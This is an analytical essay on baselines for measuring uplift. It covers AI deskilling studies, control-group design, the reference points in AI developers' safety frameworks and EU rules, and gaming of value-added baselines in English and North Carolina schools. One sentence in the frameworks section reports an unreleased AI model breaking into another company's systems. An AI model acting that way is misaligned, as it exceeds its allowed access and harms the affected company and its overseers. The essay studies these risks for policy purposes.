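However, the study was observational and mainly compared two periods, so it doesn't establish that AI caused the fall. Reiss, in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds*, gives the dates as September 2021 to March 2022, so the doctors had used AI for only a few months. Different patients came in each period, and the doctors' workload or the choice of examinations done without AI may have changed too. A comparison group of centres that never introduced AI would have shown whether detection fell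 there too. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also cautions against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

By contrast, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues, describes the study's results as a reassuring sign that doctors who use AI in colonoscopy may learn from it. Plausibly, some doctors learn and others lose skill, depending on whether they keep searching actively or wait for the software to mark something.

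A long randomised trial could settle whether using AI erodes doctors' skills. Researchers would assign some doctors to use AI for a year and others to work without it, then test both groups with and without AI. The unaided results would show any loss of skill. Recruiting people who have never relied on AI is quicker but less reliable, because they may differ in age, workplace or attitude from those who have. METR found that such people are also becoming harder to find in programming.

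### Designing a fairer control group

Random assignment balances groups only on average, so the groups in a small trial can still differ by chance. In Becker and colleagues' study, the tasks on which developers could use AI happened to be somewhat harder, judging by how long the developers had expected them to take without it. The simple difference in average times suggested a 34% slowdown, and adjusting for expected difficulty reduced it to 19%. The researchers could make this adjustment only because they had collected the developers' forecasts before assigning the tasks.

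Pre-registration, in which researchers publish their plans in advance, stops them from choosing the most flattering outcome afterwards. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the trial and their statistical plan before they learned who was in which group. They lowered the pass mark for one task after the sessions had ended, but neither they nor the people who assessed the results knew yet which group this would help. These precautions don't guarantee a good baseline, because researchers can pre-register a trial with a weak control group and follow the plan exactly.

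Equal pay and training help if they are useful to both groups. Hong and colleagues paid everyone by the hour, with a bonus for completing the trial, and gave everyone four hours of training in using AI before assigning the groups. Both groups therefore spent the same time in training, but only the AI group could use what it learned. Four hours of training in how to search for laboratory methods would have given the controls something comparable. Researchers who want to measure AI and its training as a package can reasonably leave the controls untrained, but they should then describe the uplift as the effect of the package.

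Using several control groups would answer more than one question. A trial could give one group no AI, another the internet as people normally find it, and a third last year's model, and compare each with the same group using the new model. But each group would then have fewer people. If researchers divide 150 people into three groups instead of two, the interval for each comparison becomes about 22% wider, and Hong and colleagues' trial was already too small with two.

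Researchers can use logs to check whether controls followed the rules, but only on devices they can monitor. Zhang and colleagues logged AI use on their own platform and acknowledge that they couldn't rule out its use elsewhere. People interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested lending participants restricted laptops, keeping the groups apart, and offering an amnesty at the end so that controls could admit to using AI without losing their pay. Researchers could then estimate how much cheating had reduced the measured uplift. If they excluded everyone who admitted to cheating, the groups might no longer be comparable, because struggling participants may be the most likely to cheat.

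Another suggestion was to randomize gradual product launches. A company that can't give a new tool to all its staff at once could choose at random who gets it first, and those still waiting would be the controls. Nobody would have to give up a tool they already have, which avoids much of the resistance METR encountered. But if those waiting already use an older AI system, the trial measures only what the new tool adds beyond the older one.

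### Reporting human baselines

Some evaluations compare a model's score with that of unaided people, known as a human baseline, without testing anyone who uses AI. These baselines have the same weaknesses as control groups. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI beat experts without it on three of four tests. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices' time limits varied by task and reached 13 hours for the longest. If the novices had more time on the shared questions, the extra time accounts for part of their lead.

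Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, developers should disclose how many people took part in a human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Developers should also report any difference between the human and model versions of the test, and justify any use of different summary measures for people and the model. Otherwise a developer could compare a model's best attempt with the average person's only attempt, or the model's average with the best expert's.

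Such disclosure can help readers notice a weak baseline, but it doesn't strengthen one. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compared three developers' reports with the standard in 2025. It found that the reports gave many of the recommended details inconsistently and that a few were missing from all three. One of the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed often couldn't tell from published uplift studies whether participants had been given a day or a week.

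## Reference points in AI risk thresholds

AI developers use uplift figures to help decide how much protection a model needs before release. Several have published frameworks that require stronger safeguards if a model crosses a threshold, such as giving novices meaningful help towards a biological weapon. Whether a model crosses the threshold often depends on the baseline, and in this case a high baseline benefits the developer because it makes the measured uplift smaller.

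The comparison usually concerns marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people could do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued for it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, as part of a debate about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Suppose a chatbot gives a novice instructions that are also in the public library. Evaluators who test only the chatbot will attribute to it a danger that would exist without it, and restricting it would remove its benefits without making anyone safer. Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to establish how much open models increase the risk of misuse compared with existing technology.

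*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises a six-step method for assessing the risk that releasing an open model adds. The evaluator specifies the threat, estimates the existing risk and the existing defences without open models, presents evidence of what the release adds, considers how hard the added risk is to defend against, and states the uncertainties. The paper also describes a policy brief that allows open models to be compared with either older technologies or closed models, which run on the developer's own servers. Closed models improve every few months, so a baseline that includes them rises much faster than one based only on older technologies, such as libraries.

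### Ten small steps

Suppose 10% of novices could complete a dangerous laboratory procedure with the tools of 2021. Ten AI models then come out one after another, each raising the success rate by 3 percentage points. A policy requires stronger safeguards for any model that adds 5 points, and each developer compares its model with the best one already available.

| Release | Novices who succeed | Gain over the previous release | Gain over 2021 |
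|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 3 points | 3 points |
| 2 | 16% | 3 points | 6 points |
| 5 | 25% | 3 points | 15 points |
| 10 | 40% | 3 points | 30 points |

No release crosses the threshold, yet 400 of every 1,000 novices who try now succeed, up from 100. Every developer measured its own contribution correctly, but the policy doesn't count the combined gain of 30 percentage points.

A developer could exploit this by splitting a 6-point advance into two 3-point releases. Frequent releases have the same effect even when the developer doesn't intend it, and OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it could deploy better models more often than ever.

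The total increase in risk can also go uncounted when developers release models at the same time. Suppose two developers release equally capable models on the same day, and either model alone would raise the success rate from 10% to 40%. Withdrawing one would leave the rate at 40%, so each developer can correctly claim a marginal risk of zero, even though the two releases together added 30 percentage points.

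Comparing a new model's risk with the risk from existing models is more convincing when the existing danger is permanent. Nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded, but the developer of a closed model can add safeguards or withdraw it. Equal capability at release also doesn't guarantee equal risk later. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that an open model adds little risk if it only replicates what is cheap and accessible elsewhere, but warns that users can later fine-tune it and weaken its protections. It therefore recommends setting explicit triggers for repeating the comparison after release.

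### What current frameworks compare with

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties its baseline for biological and chemical weapons to a specific year. A model reaches the High level if it gives novices meaningful help "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021", the year before ChatGPT appeared. In the example above, the second release would be 6 points over that baseline. For AI that speeds up AI research, the baseline year is 2024.

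OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document written to meet legal requirements, repeats the 2021 baseline for its second tier of biological risk. Its first tier sets no baseline date and covers models with "minimal advantage compared to publicly available information or search engines". Search engines now give AI answers. If those answers help novices much more than the tools of 2021 did, a new model that offers no advantage over them fits both tiers. The 2021 date then matters only if OpenAI puts such a model in the higher tier.

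Meta's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), reserves its critical level for a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Meta promises to stop developing such a model if the company can't reduce the risk. On a literal reading, a model no longer meets the "uniquely enable" condition once a rival's model can enable the same attack. Meta defines its two lower levels by uplift, and argues that judging outcomes instead of capabilities alone avoids overstating risk.

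The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July has a threshold for models that can replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel biological or chemical weapons. The test is whether a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A footnote defines "otherwise" as a world where the best AI models are those of 2023.

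| Threshold | Compared with | Does the baseline move? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, help for novices with known biological or chemical weapons | Tools available in 2021 | No |
| OpenAI, faster AI research | OpenAI's researchers or its rate of progress in 2024 | No |
| OpenAI, critical cyberattack capability | Nothing | There is none |
| Meta, critical level | Other ways of carrying out the attack | Yes, on a literal reading |
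| Google DeepMind, faster AI research | "Historical rates" of progress | Depends on the period chosen |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | The best AI models of 2023 | No |
| Anthropic, faster AI research | Progress without significant help from AI | Only if the estimate changes |

### Past progress as a baseline

Google DeepMind's wording in the table comes from *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to safety frameworks. A model reaches the first level when its use has substantially accelerated AI progress from historical rates. The threshold doesn't specify which years those rates cover, and it gives little advance warning because the model must already have caused the acceleration.

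Anthropic's more specific threshold is double the baseline rate of progress, or two years of baseline progress in one year. If models normally improve by a factor of 9 a year, counting both computing power and more efficient algorithms, doubling the rate means a factor of about 81. Progress must be at double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and double the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. The doubling must also plausibly be due largely to automated research.

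Leaving the AI-assisted years out of the baseline keeps it from rising with the acceleration that the threshold is supposed to detect. If progress each year were 1.5 times as fast as the year before, it would be more than double the original rate in the second year, but a comparison with the previous year would never show a doubling.

Requiring both comparisons still makes the threshold harder to reach. Suppose progress without AI would have slowed to a factor of 3 a year, but AI keeps it at 9. By Anthropic's definition, AI has doubled the rate, since two years at 3 also give 9. But the pace is no faster than before, so the threshold isn't met. Anthropic confirmed this reading in its July revision. It intends the threshold to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, and AI may go on offsetting the slowdown without causing any acceleration. Anthropic also concedes that the threshold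 has been hard to define in practice.

### When a competitor has already released

OpenAI's framework covers the case where another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI argues that such a release could raise the risk to everyone and limit how much its own safeguards can reduce that risk. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm the release, it may lower its requirements, as long as this doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to support its claim that it is more protective.

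*OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025), a news report, connected the clause with commercial pressure to release models quickly and noted that OpenAI had been accused of lowering its safety standards. The requirement to keep stronger safeguards than the rival limits how far OpenAI can relax its own, but that limit depends on the least careful developer.

OpenAI can relax its safeguards, keep them stronger than a rival's, and still leave the public worse off. Suppose the rival's safeguards stop 90% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's stop 99%. If the two systems fail independently, someone who tries both gets help from at least one 10.9% of the time. If OpenAI relaxes its safeguards to 91%, they are still stronger than the rival's, but the figure rises to 18.1%. If every request that gets past OpenAI's safeguards also gets past the rival's, the figure stays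 at 10%. OpenAI would need to know how much the failures overlap before it could claim that relaxing its safeguards adds no risk.

OpenAI also considers competitors outside this clause. When its internal safety group judges whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient, one factor is the baseline risk from other companies' models. The three conditions don't apply to that review, so OpenAI can measure a model's capability against a 2021 baseline and still judge its safeguards partly against the current market.

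Anthropic has moved further towards relative judgments. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. The 2026 policy no longer promises to pause regardless of what competitors do. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

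In exchange, Anthropic promises to disclose more. In its risk reports, it must analyse the absolute risk that remains after its own safeguards, and acknowledge when that risk is significant even if Anthropic's share of it is small. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* paraphrased the marginal argument as "because you should see the other guy". If such an argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and a separate oversight trust must approve the report.

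Anthropic's competitor commitments mostly push it toward stronger safeguards. If it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will match or exceed them, but a single such competitor without strong safeguards releases Anthropic from this second commitment. The policy says Anthropic would also strongly consider pausing in other cases, but leaves that decision to the company.

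### The EU's reference models

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers of the most capable models a way to comply with EU law. They must assess each model's risks before it goes on the market and judge whether those risks are acceptable, using risk tiers they define and justify. A developer can avoid some of the work by showing that a model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model.

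According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, such a model needs no independent external evaluation if the reference model has been shown to comply with the Code. The judgment rests partly on benchmark scores. *Overview of the Code of Practice* also mentions an exemption from publishing summaries. OpenAI uses the rule in its governance framework too, where a qualifying model's risk report needs no update at the six-monthly review.

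The EU rule is stricter than a marginal risk test. With a 5-point threshold, a marginal test allows an increase of almost 5 points, while the EU rule allows roughly none. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together. If the developer can show that Opus, the most capable, is safe, it can apply similar safeguards to Sonnet and rely on the comparison.

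Small increases can still accumulate if the reference moves. Suppose the tests can't distinguish models that differ by less than 1 point. If each new model can serve as the reference for the next, the tenth can end up almost 10 points above the original reference. Comparing all ten with the same fully assessed model keeps the total increase below 1 point. A sound rule would therefore require every reference model to have gone through a full assessment.

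Developers also need to know the reference model well, which is difficult if it is a competitor's closed product. If someone discovers a serious flaw in it, every model approved by comparison needs to be reassessed. Meeting these conditions takes time, which removes some of the savings that make the rule attractive. Developers also still have an incentive to test the new model carelessly, since a low score on dangerous tasks makes it look similar to a safer one.

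### The price of a fixed reference

A baseline tied to a fixed date stops the drift, but it becomes harder to measure each year. Even Hong and colleagues' control group, which was not allowed to use AI, had four more years of online videos and web pages than people had in 2021. Soon it may be hard to find novices who didn't learn to study with AI. Researchers could reuse an old control group's results, but only for the tasks that group attempted, and today's participants may differ from it in other ways. Anthropic's 2023 baseline is also hard to measure because companies withdraw old models.

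A dated baseline can also make existing risks look like they come from a new model. Suppose 10% of novices succeeded with 2021 tools, 40% succeed with a model anyone can download, and 25% succeed with a new small model. The new model is 15 points above the 2021 baseline, but novices can already do better with the downloadable model. Strict safeguards on the new model would inconvenience its users and stop few attackers. Reporting comparisons with both 2021 tools and currently available models would distinguish the total danger from the new model's contribution, but would require a second control group.

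**Cumulative limits** add the increments together. Anthropic's 2024 policy, for example, called for a comprehensive assessment of its own models after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements. In the ten-release example, one company could assess its models whenever the total since its last full assessment reached 5 points, which would happen at every second release. The company would then have to examine the growing risk, but the risk wouldn't be capped. If ten companies each made one release, no company's total would reach 5 points.

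An industry-wide limit would require someone to track the total across companies. If the cap were 15 points above the 2021 level, the first five releases would use it up, and the sixth would need safeguards or a delay even though it adds no more than the first. This would give developers a reason to release early.

**Absolute limits** depend on what a model can do, regardless of what else is available. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes capability thresholds as the most common type in safety frameworks, where they serve as a proxy for risk. The proxy is imperfect because risk also depends on the likelihood of harm, and a model open to everyone poses more danger than the same model restricted to a few trusted users.

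OpenAI applied a limit of this kind in September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. With suitable tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The threshold doesn't depend on a baseline, so a series of small improvements would eventually cross it too.

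The limit burdened OpenAI even before the company confirmed that Astra had reached it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI paused training for about two weeks and introduced monitoring that needs roughly 20% more computing power, partly because of a separate incident in which an unreleased model broke into another company's systems. Anthropic objects to unconditional promises because a developer that observes such limits alone faces these delays and extra computing needs while its competitors carry on.

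Absolute thresholds also reveal little until a model reaches one. OpenAI removed the Low and Medium levels from its framework in 2025 because they played no part in its operations. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary, argued that the levels had helped people think about how dangerous different models were. With only High and Critical left, a model's rating doesn't change as the model approaches High.

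Finally, the company that sets an absolute limit can usually rewrite it. In August 2026, when OpenAI suspected that Astra had reached the Critical level, it announced that it was rewriting the framework. It had said in 2025 that it expected to update the document before any model got that far, so the timing alone is not evidence of evasion. *Silent Revision* quotes a clearer loosening from another framework, which at first ruled out releasing high-risk models externally and later allowed it with sufficient safeguards. The EU Code requires developers to record how and why they change their frameworks. Outsiders who can see that record can tell when a limit has changed, but they can't prevent the change.

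## Value-added measures of schools and teachers

Schools have often influenced the measure used to judge them, as companies do when they write their own risk limits, because teachers recorded the baseline scores from which the authorities measured their pupils' progress. Education also has better data on depressed baselines than most fields, because governments have tracked millions of pupils from one test to the next.

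### From pupils' scores to a school's value added

A value-added model credits a school or teacher with the part of pupils' results that earlier scores don't predict. The calculation has three steps:

1. Fit a line to the scores of all pupils in the country: predicted score = a + b × earlier score.
2. Subtract each pupil's predicted score from the actual one.
3. Average these differences over the pupils of one school, or of one teacher.

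Statisticians often write the whole model as a single regression,

y = a + bx + v + e,

where y is the later score, x the earlier score, v the school's value added, and e everything else that affected the pupil, including luck. Many models also include pupils' background or several earlier scores.

Suppose the national line is 30 + 0.6 × earlier score, and a small school has three pupils. The last two columns show what happens if the school's teachers record every earlier score 5 points too low.

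| Pupil | Earlier score | Predicted | Actual | Difference | Predicted from the lowered score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 54 | 55 | +1 | 51 | +4 |
| B | 50 | 60 | 62 | +2 | 57 | +5 |
| C | 60 | 66 | 66 | 0 | 63 | +3 |
| School average | | | | +1 | | +4 |

The school's value added rises from 1 to 4, although its pupils know no more than before. Each point taken off the baseline raises value added by b points, here 0.6, whereas it would raise a simple gain by a full point. An earlier test that predicts later results well usually has a larger b, so lowering scores on it raises value added more.

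Value added is measured relative to the national line, which moves if many schools understate their baselines. If schools with 90% of the country's pupils record baselines 5 points too low, the line rises by about 2.7 points. Those schools then gain only about 0.3 points each, while schools that record accurate baselines lose about 2.7.

According to FFT Education Datalab, which analyses school data, officials in England have grouped pupils with similar earlier results instead of fitting a line, and compared each pupil with the national average for the group. The average describes individual children poorly. In Education Datalab's *Seven things you might not know about our schools* (2016), only 55% of pupils finished primary school within a third of a level (a level was meant to represent about two years' learning) of the average for their age-seven result.

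### Infant schools and all-through primaries

Most English children attend one primary school from age four to eleven. A minority go to an infant school until seven and then to a separate junior school. For many years, teachers assessed all of them at seven, at the end of Key Stage 1, and again at eleven, at the end of Key Stage 2.

The age-seven results were therefore both the final results for infant schools, which wanted them high, and the baseline for pupils' progress to age eleven, which gave all-through primaries a reason to want them low. Junior schools used the infant schools' scores as their baseline and often complained that they were too high.

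FFT Education Datalab tested this complaint in 2015 using national records. Infant schools appeared more effective than primaries from age five to seven, while junior schools appeared less effective than primaries from seven to eleven. But over the whole period from five to eleven, infant and junior schools together did as well as primaries. Datalab suspected the age-seven scores, because it would be odd for infant schools to be consistently excellent and junior schools consistently poor by just enough to cancel out.

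According to the researchers, external markers graded the age-seven tests until 2003, and infant schools scored only slightly higher than primaries. After teachers took over the assessment, the gap widened considerably. Tes' *Are schools altering results* (2015), a news report on the study, describes a sharp fall in the primaries' scores while the infant schools' scores held steady. Mainly because of this pattern, the researchers attributed the gap to depressed baselines in primaries rather than inflated results in infant schools.

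School reorganisations provided a second test. Many infant and junior schools merged into all-through primaries, which turned the age-seven result from an outcome into a baseline. The infant schools' high value added faded after the mergers.

The difference was largest among strong pupils. Teachers in primary schools became especially reluctant to award Level 3, the top level that most able seven-year-olds could reach. The official progress measure treated all Level 3 pupils alike, so a child who only just reached the level had to make as much progress as one well above it. A cautious teacher could avoid this by awarding the borderline child a high Level 2.

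Rebecca Allen, who directed the research, told Tes that this was a matter of subjective judgement rather than the kind of cheating where staff rub out pupils' answers. She also thought that some primaries did it more than others and some not at all, and that teachers were probably acting in their school's interest without instructions from the head.

### Other explanations for the gap

Withey and Turner (2013), in *The analysis of SATS results as a measure of pupil progress across*, educational transitions, found the same pattern in published results for more than 13,000 schools in most years. Their figures for 2012 are:

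| Measure | All-through primaries | Separate schools | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score at seven | 15.01 | 15.84 (infant) | +0.83 |
| Value added from seven to eleven | 100.03 | 99.39 (junior) | −0.64 |
| Average score at eleven | 28.32 | 28.40 (junior) | +0.08 |

The gap in value added was larger than the gap between pupils who received free school meals and those who did not. The median junior school ranked only at the 30th percentile of all schools.

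One possible explanation is that infant schools had abler pupils, but if so, the advantage had disappeared by sixteen. FFT Education Datalab's *Why do pupils who went to infant and first schools appear to underperform at Key Stage 4?* (2018) followed pupils to their exams at that age. At seven, 13% of pupils in infant and first schools (which take children until eight or nine) were in the highest band, compared with 8% in primaries. By sixteen the two groups' average results were nearly identical, at 49.2 and 48.9 points. Pupils from similarly deprived areas also did about equally well in both systems.

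The advantage could have been real and then lost when children changed schools. If a new building and new teachers set pupils back, junior schools really would add less. That would explain the equal results at eleven, but not why the gap widened when the method of assessment changed. It may still explain part of the gap. When the researchers measured progress from the age-five assessment instead, the primaries' lead over junior and middle schools shrank by more than half but did not vanish.

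Withey and Turner's own explanation is that infant schools prepared pupils for the age-seven tests because the schools were judged on them, while primaries had no reason to do so and some reason not to. Pupils soon forget what they crammed, so both groups would reach the same level at eleven. On this account, primaries had lower baselines because their pupils performed worse on the tests, not because teachers marked them down.

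The timing of the change is also less clear than the 2015 study suggests. Twigg (2004), then a junior education minister, told Parliament that the new system would cover all schools from the 2004–05 school year, after a trial in selected areas. Withey and Turner write that schools had always marked the age-seven tests themselves. If they are right, the reform gave more weight to teachers' judgement but did not replace outside markers.

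*Evaluation of the trial assessment arrangements for key stage 1* (Shorrocks-Taylor, Swinnerton and colleagues, 2004) examined that trial, mainly through 107 schools, and found no sign that the new system had affected infant schools and primaries differently. This is evidence against an immediate drop in the primaries' scores. But the trial lasted only one year and included training and outside checks on teachers' judgements, so schools may have become more cautious later.

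It is unclear which side was wrong. Steady scores in infant schools suggest honest marking only if seven-year-olds' real attainment was also steady. The mergers don't settle the question either, because infant teachers who had been inflating scores would stop once those scores became their new school's baseline.

Later data suggest that infant schools were generous. FFT Education Datalab's *What can we learn from Key Stage 1 scaled scores* (2018) used test scores and teachers' assessments for over 100,000 pupils from about 2,400 schools. Infant schools were more likely than primaries to say that a child with a given test score had met the expected standard. Across the sample, 77% of pupils met the standard in reading according to their teachers, but only 68% did according to the test. Infant and first schools are only about a tenth of schools with pupils that age, so primaries were probably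 generous by this measure too, though less so. The test may have set a stricter standard than teachers were using, and England had changed its assessment system since the 2015 study. Still, the Datalab researchers wrote that there might be "a bit of both".

There is strong evidence that the two kinds of school applied different standards and that the difference matched their incentives. Primary schools plausibly caused most of the difference, but this is much less certain.

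A headteacher quoted by Tes doubted that a primary school would want low scores at age seven, because inspectors would see poor progress in the early years. If progress from five to seven and progress from seven to eleven count equally, a low score at seven reduces the first by as much as it raises the second, so the total doesn't change. However, the league tables reported only progress from seven to eleven for primaries.

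### The ratchet effect

A school can also lower its next baseline by teaching less well this year. The incentive to hold back because good results now raise later targets is called the ratchet effect. Martin Weitzman analysed it in 1980 using a model of workers who earn bonuses for beating a target that rises with their past output. An extra unit of output raises a worker's current bonus but makes every later bonus harder to earn, so workers produce less than they would under a fixed target.

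Holding back is hard to detect. If workers do it by the same amount every year, an observer sees only low output, which could have many causes. Macartney (2016), in *The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability*, got around this problem by comparing schools that keep their pupils for different lengths of time.

From the 1996–97 school year, North Carolina paid a bonus to all teachers and the principal of a school if its pupils beat a target based on their earlier scores. Some schools ended at grade five, and others at grade six or eight. A school that ended at grade five never had to beat the targets that its grade-five results created, because another school taught those pupils next.

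Suppose 0.8 points of every extra point a pupil gains this year carry over to next year's score, while next year's target rises by a full point. The school is then 0.2 points worse off next year. Ignoring discounting, one extra point in grade five is worth:

- 1 point to a school that ends at grade five,
- 0.8 points to a school that ends at grade six,
- about 0.51 points to a school that ends at grade eight, which loses 0.2, then 0.16, then 0.13 points in the following years.

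In grade four, the values are 0.8 points for the school that ends at grade five and about 0.41 for the one that ends at grade eight. The gap between the schools is therefore wider in grade five (0.49) than in grade four (0.39). Macartney looked for this pattern in scores from 1994 to 2005, adjusting for differences in pupils, schools and teachers.

| Rise in average score after the bonus began | Schools ending at grade five | Schools ending at grade eight | Difference |
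|---|---|---|---|
| Grade five | 8.77 | 7.31 | 1.46 |
| Grade four | 7.52 | 7.05 | 0.47 |

The difference was 0.99 points larger in grade five, or 5.9% of a standard deviation of pupils' scores. Other versions of the calculation gave 4.7% to 5.9%, and comparisons with schools ending at grade six gave 3.9% to 5.6%. These effects are substantial compared with the estimates Macartney cites, in which teachers account for 8% to 15% of a standard deviation. Scores rose in every type of school after the bonus began, so the ratchet slowed improvement but did not reverse it.

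Comparing two grades in the same schools rules out other causes, such as better-off families moving towards one type of school, if they affected both grades equally. When Macartney excluded schools that had changed their range of grades, the estimate for schools ending at grade eight grew. The estimate for schools ending at grade six was no longer statistically significant, but only 36 such schools remained.

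Macartney could not observe effort directly, so the effect might also have come from principals moving their best teachers to the grades where high scores would raise later targets least. The records show that some did this. But about half the effect came from teachers who had not changed grade since the reform, which suggests that effort was the main cause.

Macartney proposes raising the target only by as much as the pupils' own scores will rise. In the example, a target that rises by 0.8 points for each extra point would leave the school no worse off next year. But an easier target may give teachers less reason to work hard now. A value-added regression already uses a b below 1, but b reflects how well pupils' scores persist in general. If the gains from good teaching fade faster than scores do in general, a teacher who does well this year still makes next year's value added harder to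 earn.

### Autumn and spring baselines

The date of the first test can lower a baseline even if no one deliberately underperforms. Suppose a pupil scores 50 in May, 46 in September after the summer holiday, and 58 the following May. The gain is 12 points if the September test is the baseline, but only 8 if the first May test is.

American evaluators met this problem in Title I, the federal programme for schools with many poor children. In the 1970s and early 1980s, projects that tested pupils in autumn and again in spring reported larger gains than those that tested once a year. Robert Linn and colleagues reviewed the reasons in 1982. The reasons included forgetting over the summer, practice on the test, teaching aimed at the test, and the selection of pupils for their low first scores, which produces regression to the mean.

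An autumn baseline is reasonable for measuring what a school does during term, since the school doesn't control the holidays. A spring baseline is better for a programme meant to produce lasting gains, because it counts what pupils forget over the summer. Comparing schools that use different baselines is unfair, whichever baseline is right.

Macartney notes that pupils in North Carolina took their first test in September of grade three and all later tests in May or June. The September test served only as a baseline, so a school could gain from a poor result without losing any bonus for it. The later tests also counted as outcomes. Macartney's study does not examine whether schools depressed the September scores, but this is unlikely to explain the ratchet result because all the schools compared faced the same timetable.

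### Pupils with the same earlier score

Even an accurate earlier score may not make two classes comparable. Using North Carolina data, Jesse Rothstein found in 2010 that pupils' grade-five teachers appeared to affect their progress in grade four. A teacher can't influence what a child learned the year before, so schools must have been assigning pupils to teachers in ways related to their past progress. If a teacher receives many children after an unusually bad year, some of them will recover whoever teaches them, and a simple value-added model attributes that recovery to the teacher.

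Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff reached a more favourable conclusion in 2014. They found that when a teacher moved between schools or grades, average scores in the grade changed by about as much as the teacher's earlier value added predicted. The change should have been small if value added mostly reflected which pupils a teacher was given. Rothstein later argued that the pupils also tended to change when the teachers did, so the dispute continued.

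Both studies are about whether earlier scores adequately account for differences between pupils, not whether anyone has lowered those scores. Chetty and colleagues' data also came mostly from a period when teachers had little at stake in their value-added scores. Their result is good evidence that a baseline can work when nobody has manipulated it, but it can't show that people will leave the baseline alone once pay depends on it.

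A school's value-added score also depends on which factors the measure considers besides prior attainment. FFT Education Datalab compared the 2017 value-added scores of English primary schools with a version that also considers factors such as poverty, ethnicity and month of birth. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.92, but around 300 schools' scores differed by at least two points on the test scale.

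### England's baseline at age four

External marking is the simplest protection against teachers who mark pupils down. It would not help if Withey and Turner's explanation is correct, because an outside marker would still give unprepared pupils the low scores they earned. It is also hard to arrange for children too young to write their answers.

England now sets the baseline with a test at the start of school. Before introducing such a test, the government ran a randomised trial to see whether schools would game it. The Department for Education's *Reception baseline research* (2015) reports that 153 schools tested 5,368 children in autumn 2014. The government told one group of schools that the results would be used to hold them to account, and told the other group that the results were only for teaching.

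Children averaged 61.8 marks in the first group and 64.5 in the second, a difference of 2.7 marks (4.2%). This difference would have been significant if the children's scores were independent. But children in the same school have similar scores. Allowing for this, the 95% interval ran from −0.8 to 6.2 marks, so the data are compatible with both no gaming and a good deal of it.

Outside testers later retested 250 of the children. If schools in the first group had recorded scores 2.7 marks too low, their pupils would have appeared to gain about 2.7 marks more than the others by the retest. They gained only 0.6 marks more, 13.0 against 12.4. That suggests the gap was mostly a real difference between the pupils, although 250 children are too few to be sure. The teaching group may also have suspected that the results would count, because the government had announced its plans in March 2014. A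 larger retest would be a useful routine check, since a school that lowers its baseline scores can't control what an outside tester finds.

The current test, the Reception Baseline Assessment, has been compulsory since 2021. According to the Department for Education's *Reception baseline assessment* guidance, children take it within six weeks of starting reception, the first year of school. It covers early mathematics, language and literacy. The first progress measures based on it are due in summer 2028, when the children who started in 2021–22 finish primary school. The age-seven assessments that served as the old baseline became optional in 2023–24, so most official data don't include them for these children.

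The design leaves less room for judgement than the old teacher assessments did. Under the Department for Education's *2026 reception baseline assessment* rules, software marks some answers and a member of the school's staff marks the rest. EdCentral, an education research site, reports that schools receive short written descriptions of how pupils did but don't see the scores until the children reach their final year. A school therefore can't calculate how much a low mark would help, but it doesn't need to, because a lower baseline never hurts under this measure. Staff can still deny a hesitant four-year-old the benefit of the doubt or test the child at a bad time.

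The wait of almost seven years probably weakens the temptation to depress baseline scores, since the teacher who gives the test may have left before the school benefits. It also makes the baseline less informative. *The reception baseline assessment does not align with screen guidance* (Pierlejewski, 2026) reports research that found the test stressful and inaccurate. A noisy test has a smaller b, which reduces the reward for depressing scores, but the model then adjusts less for what children could do when they arrived. Schools with weak intakes would look worse than they should. No 2028 results exist yet to show how large this problem is.

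### Baselines recorded by another school

A junior school couldn't depress the scores its pupils brought from an infant school, so its baseline met the independence condition. The baseline was still unfair, because the infant school had its own reasons to want high scores. Having another institution measure the baseline helps only if that institution gains nothing from a high or low result.

The same conflict arises in North Carolina, where a school that ends at grade five raises its pupils' scores and leaves the next school with a harder target. Macartney treats this as a burden that the first school passes on. Being able to pass it on makes the first school work harder, which is good for the pupils, but it also makes the second school look worse.

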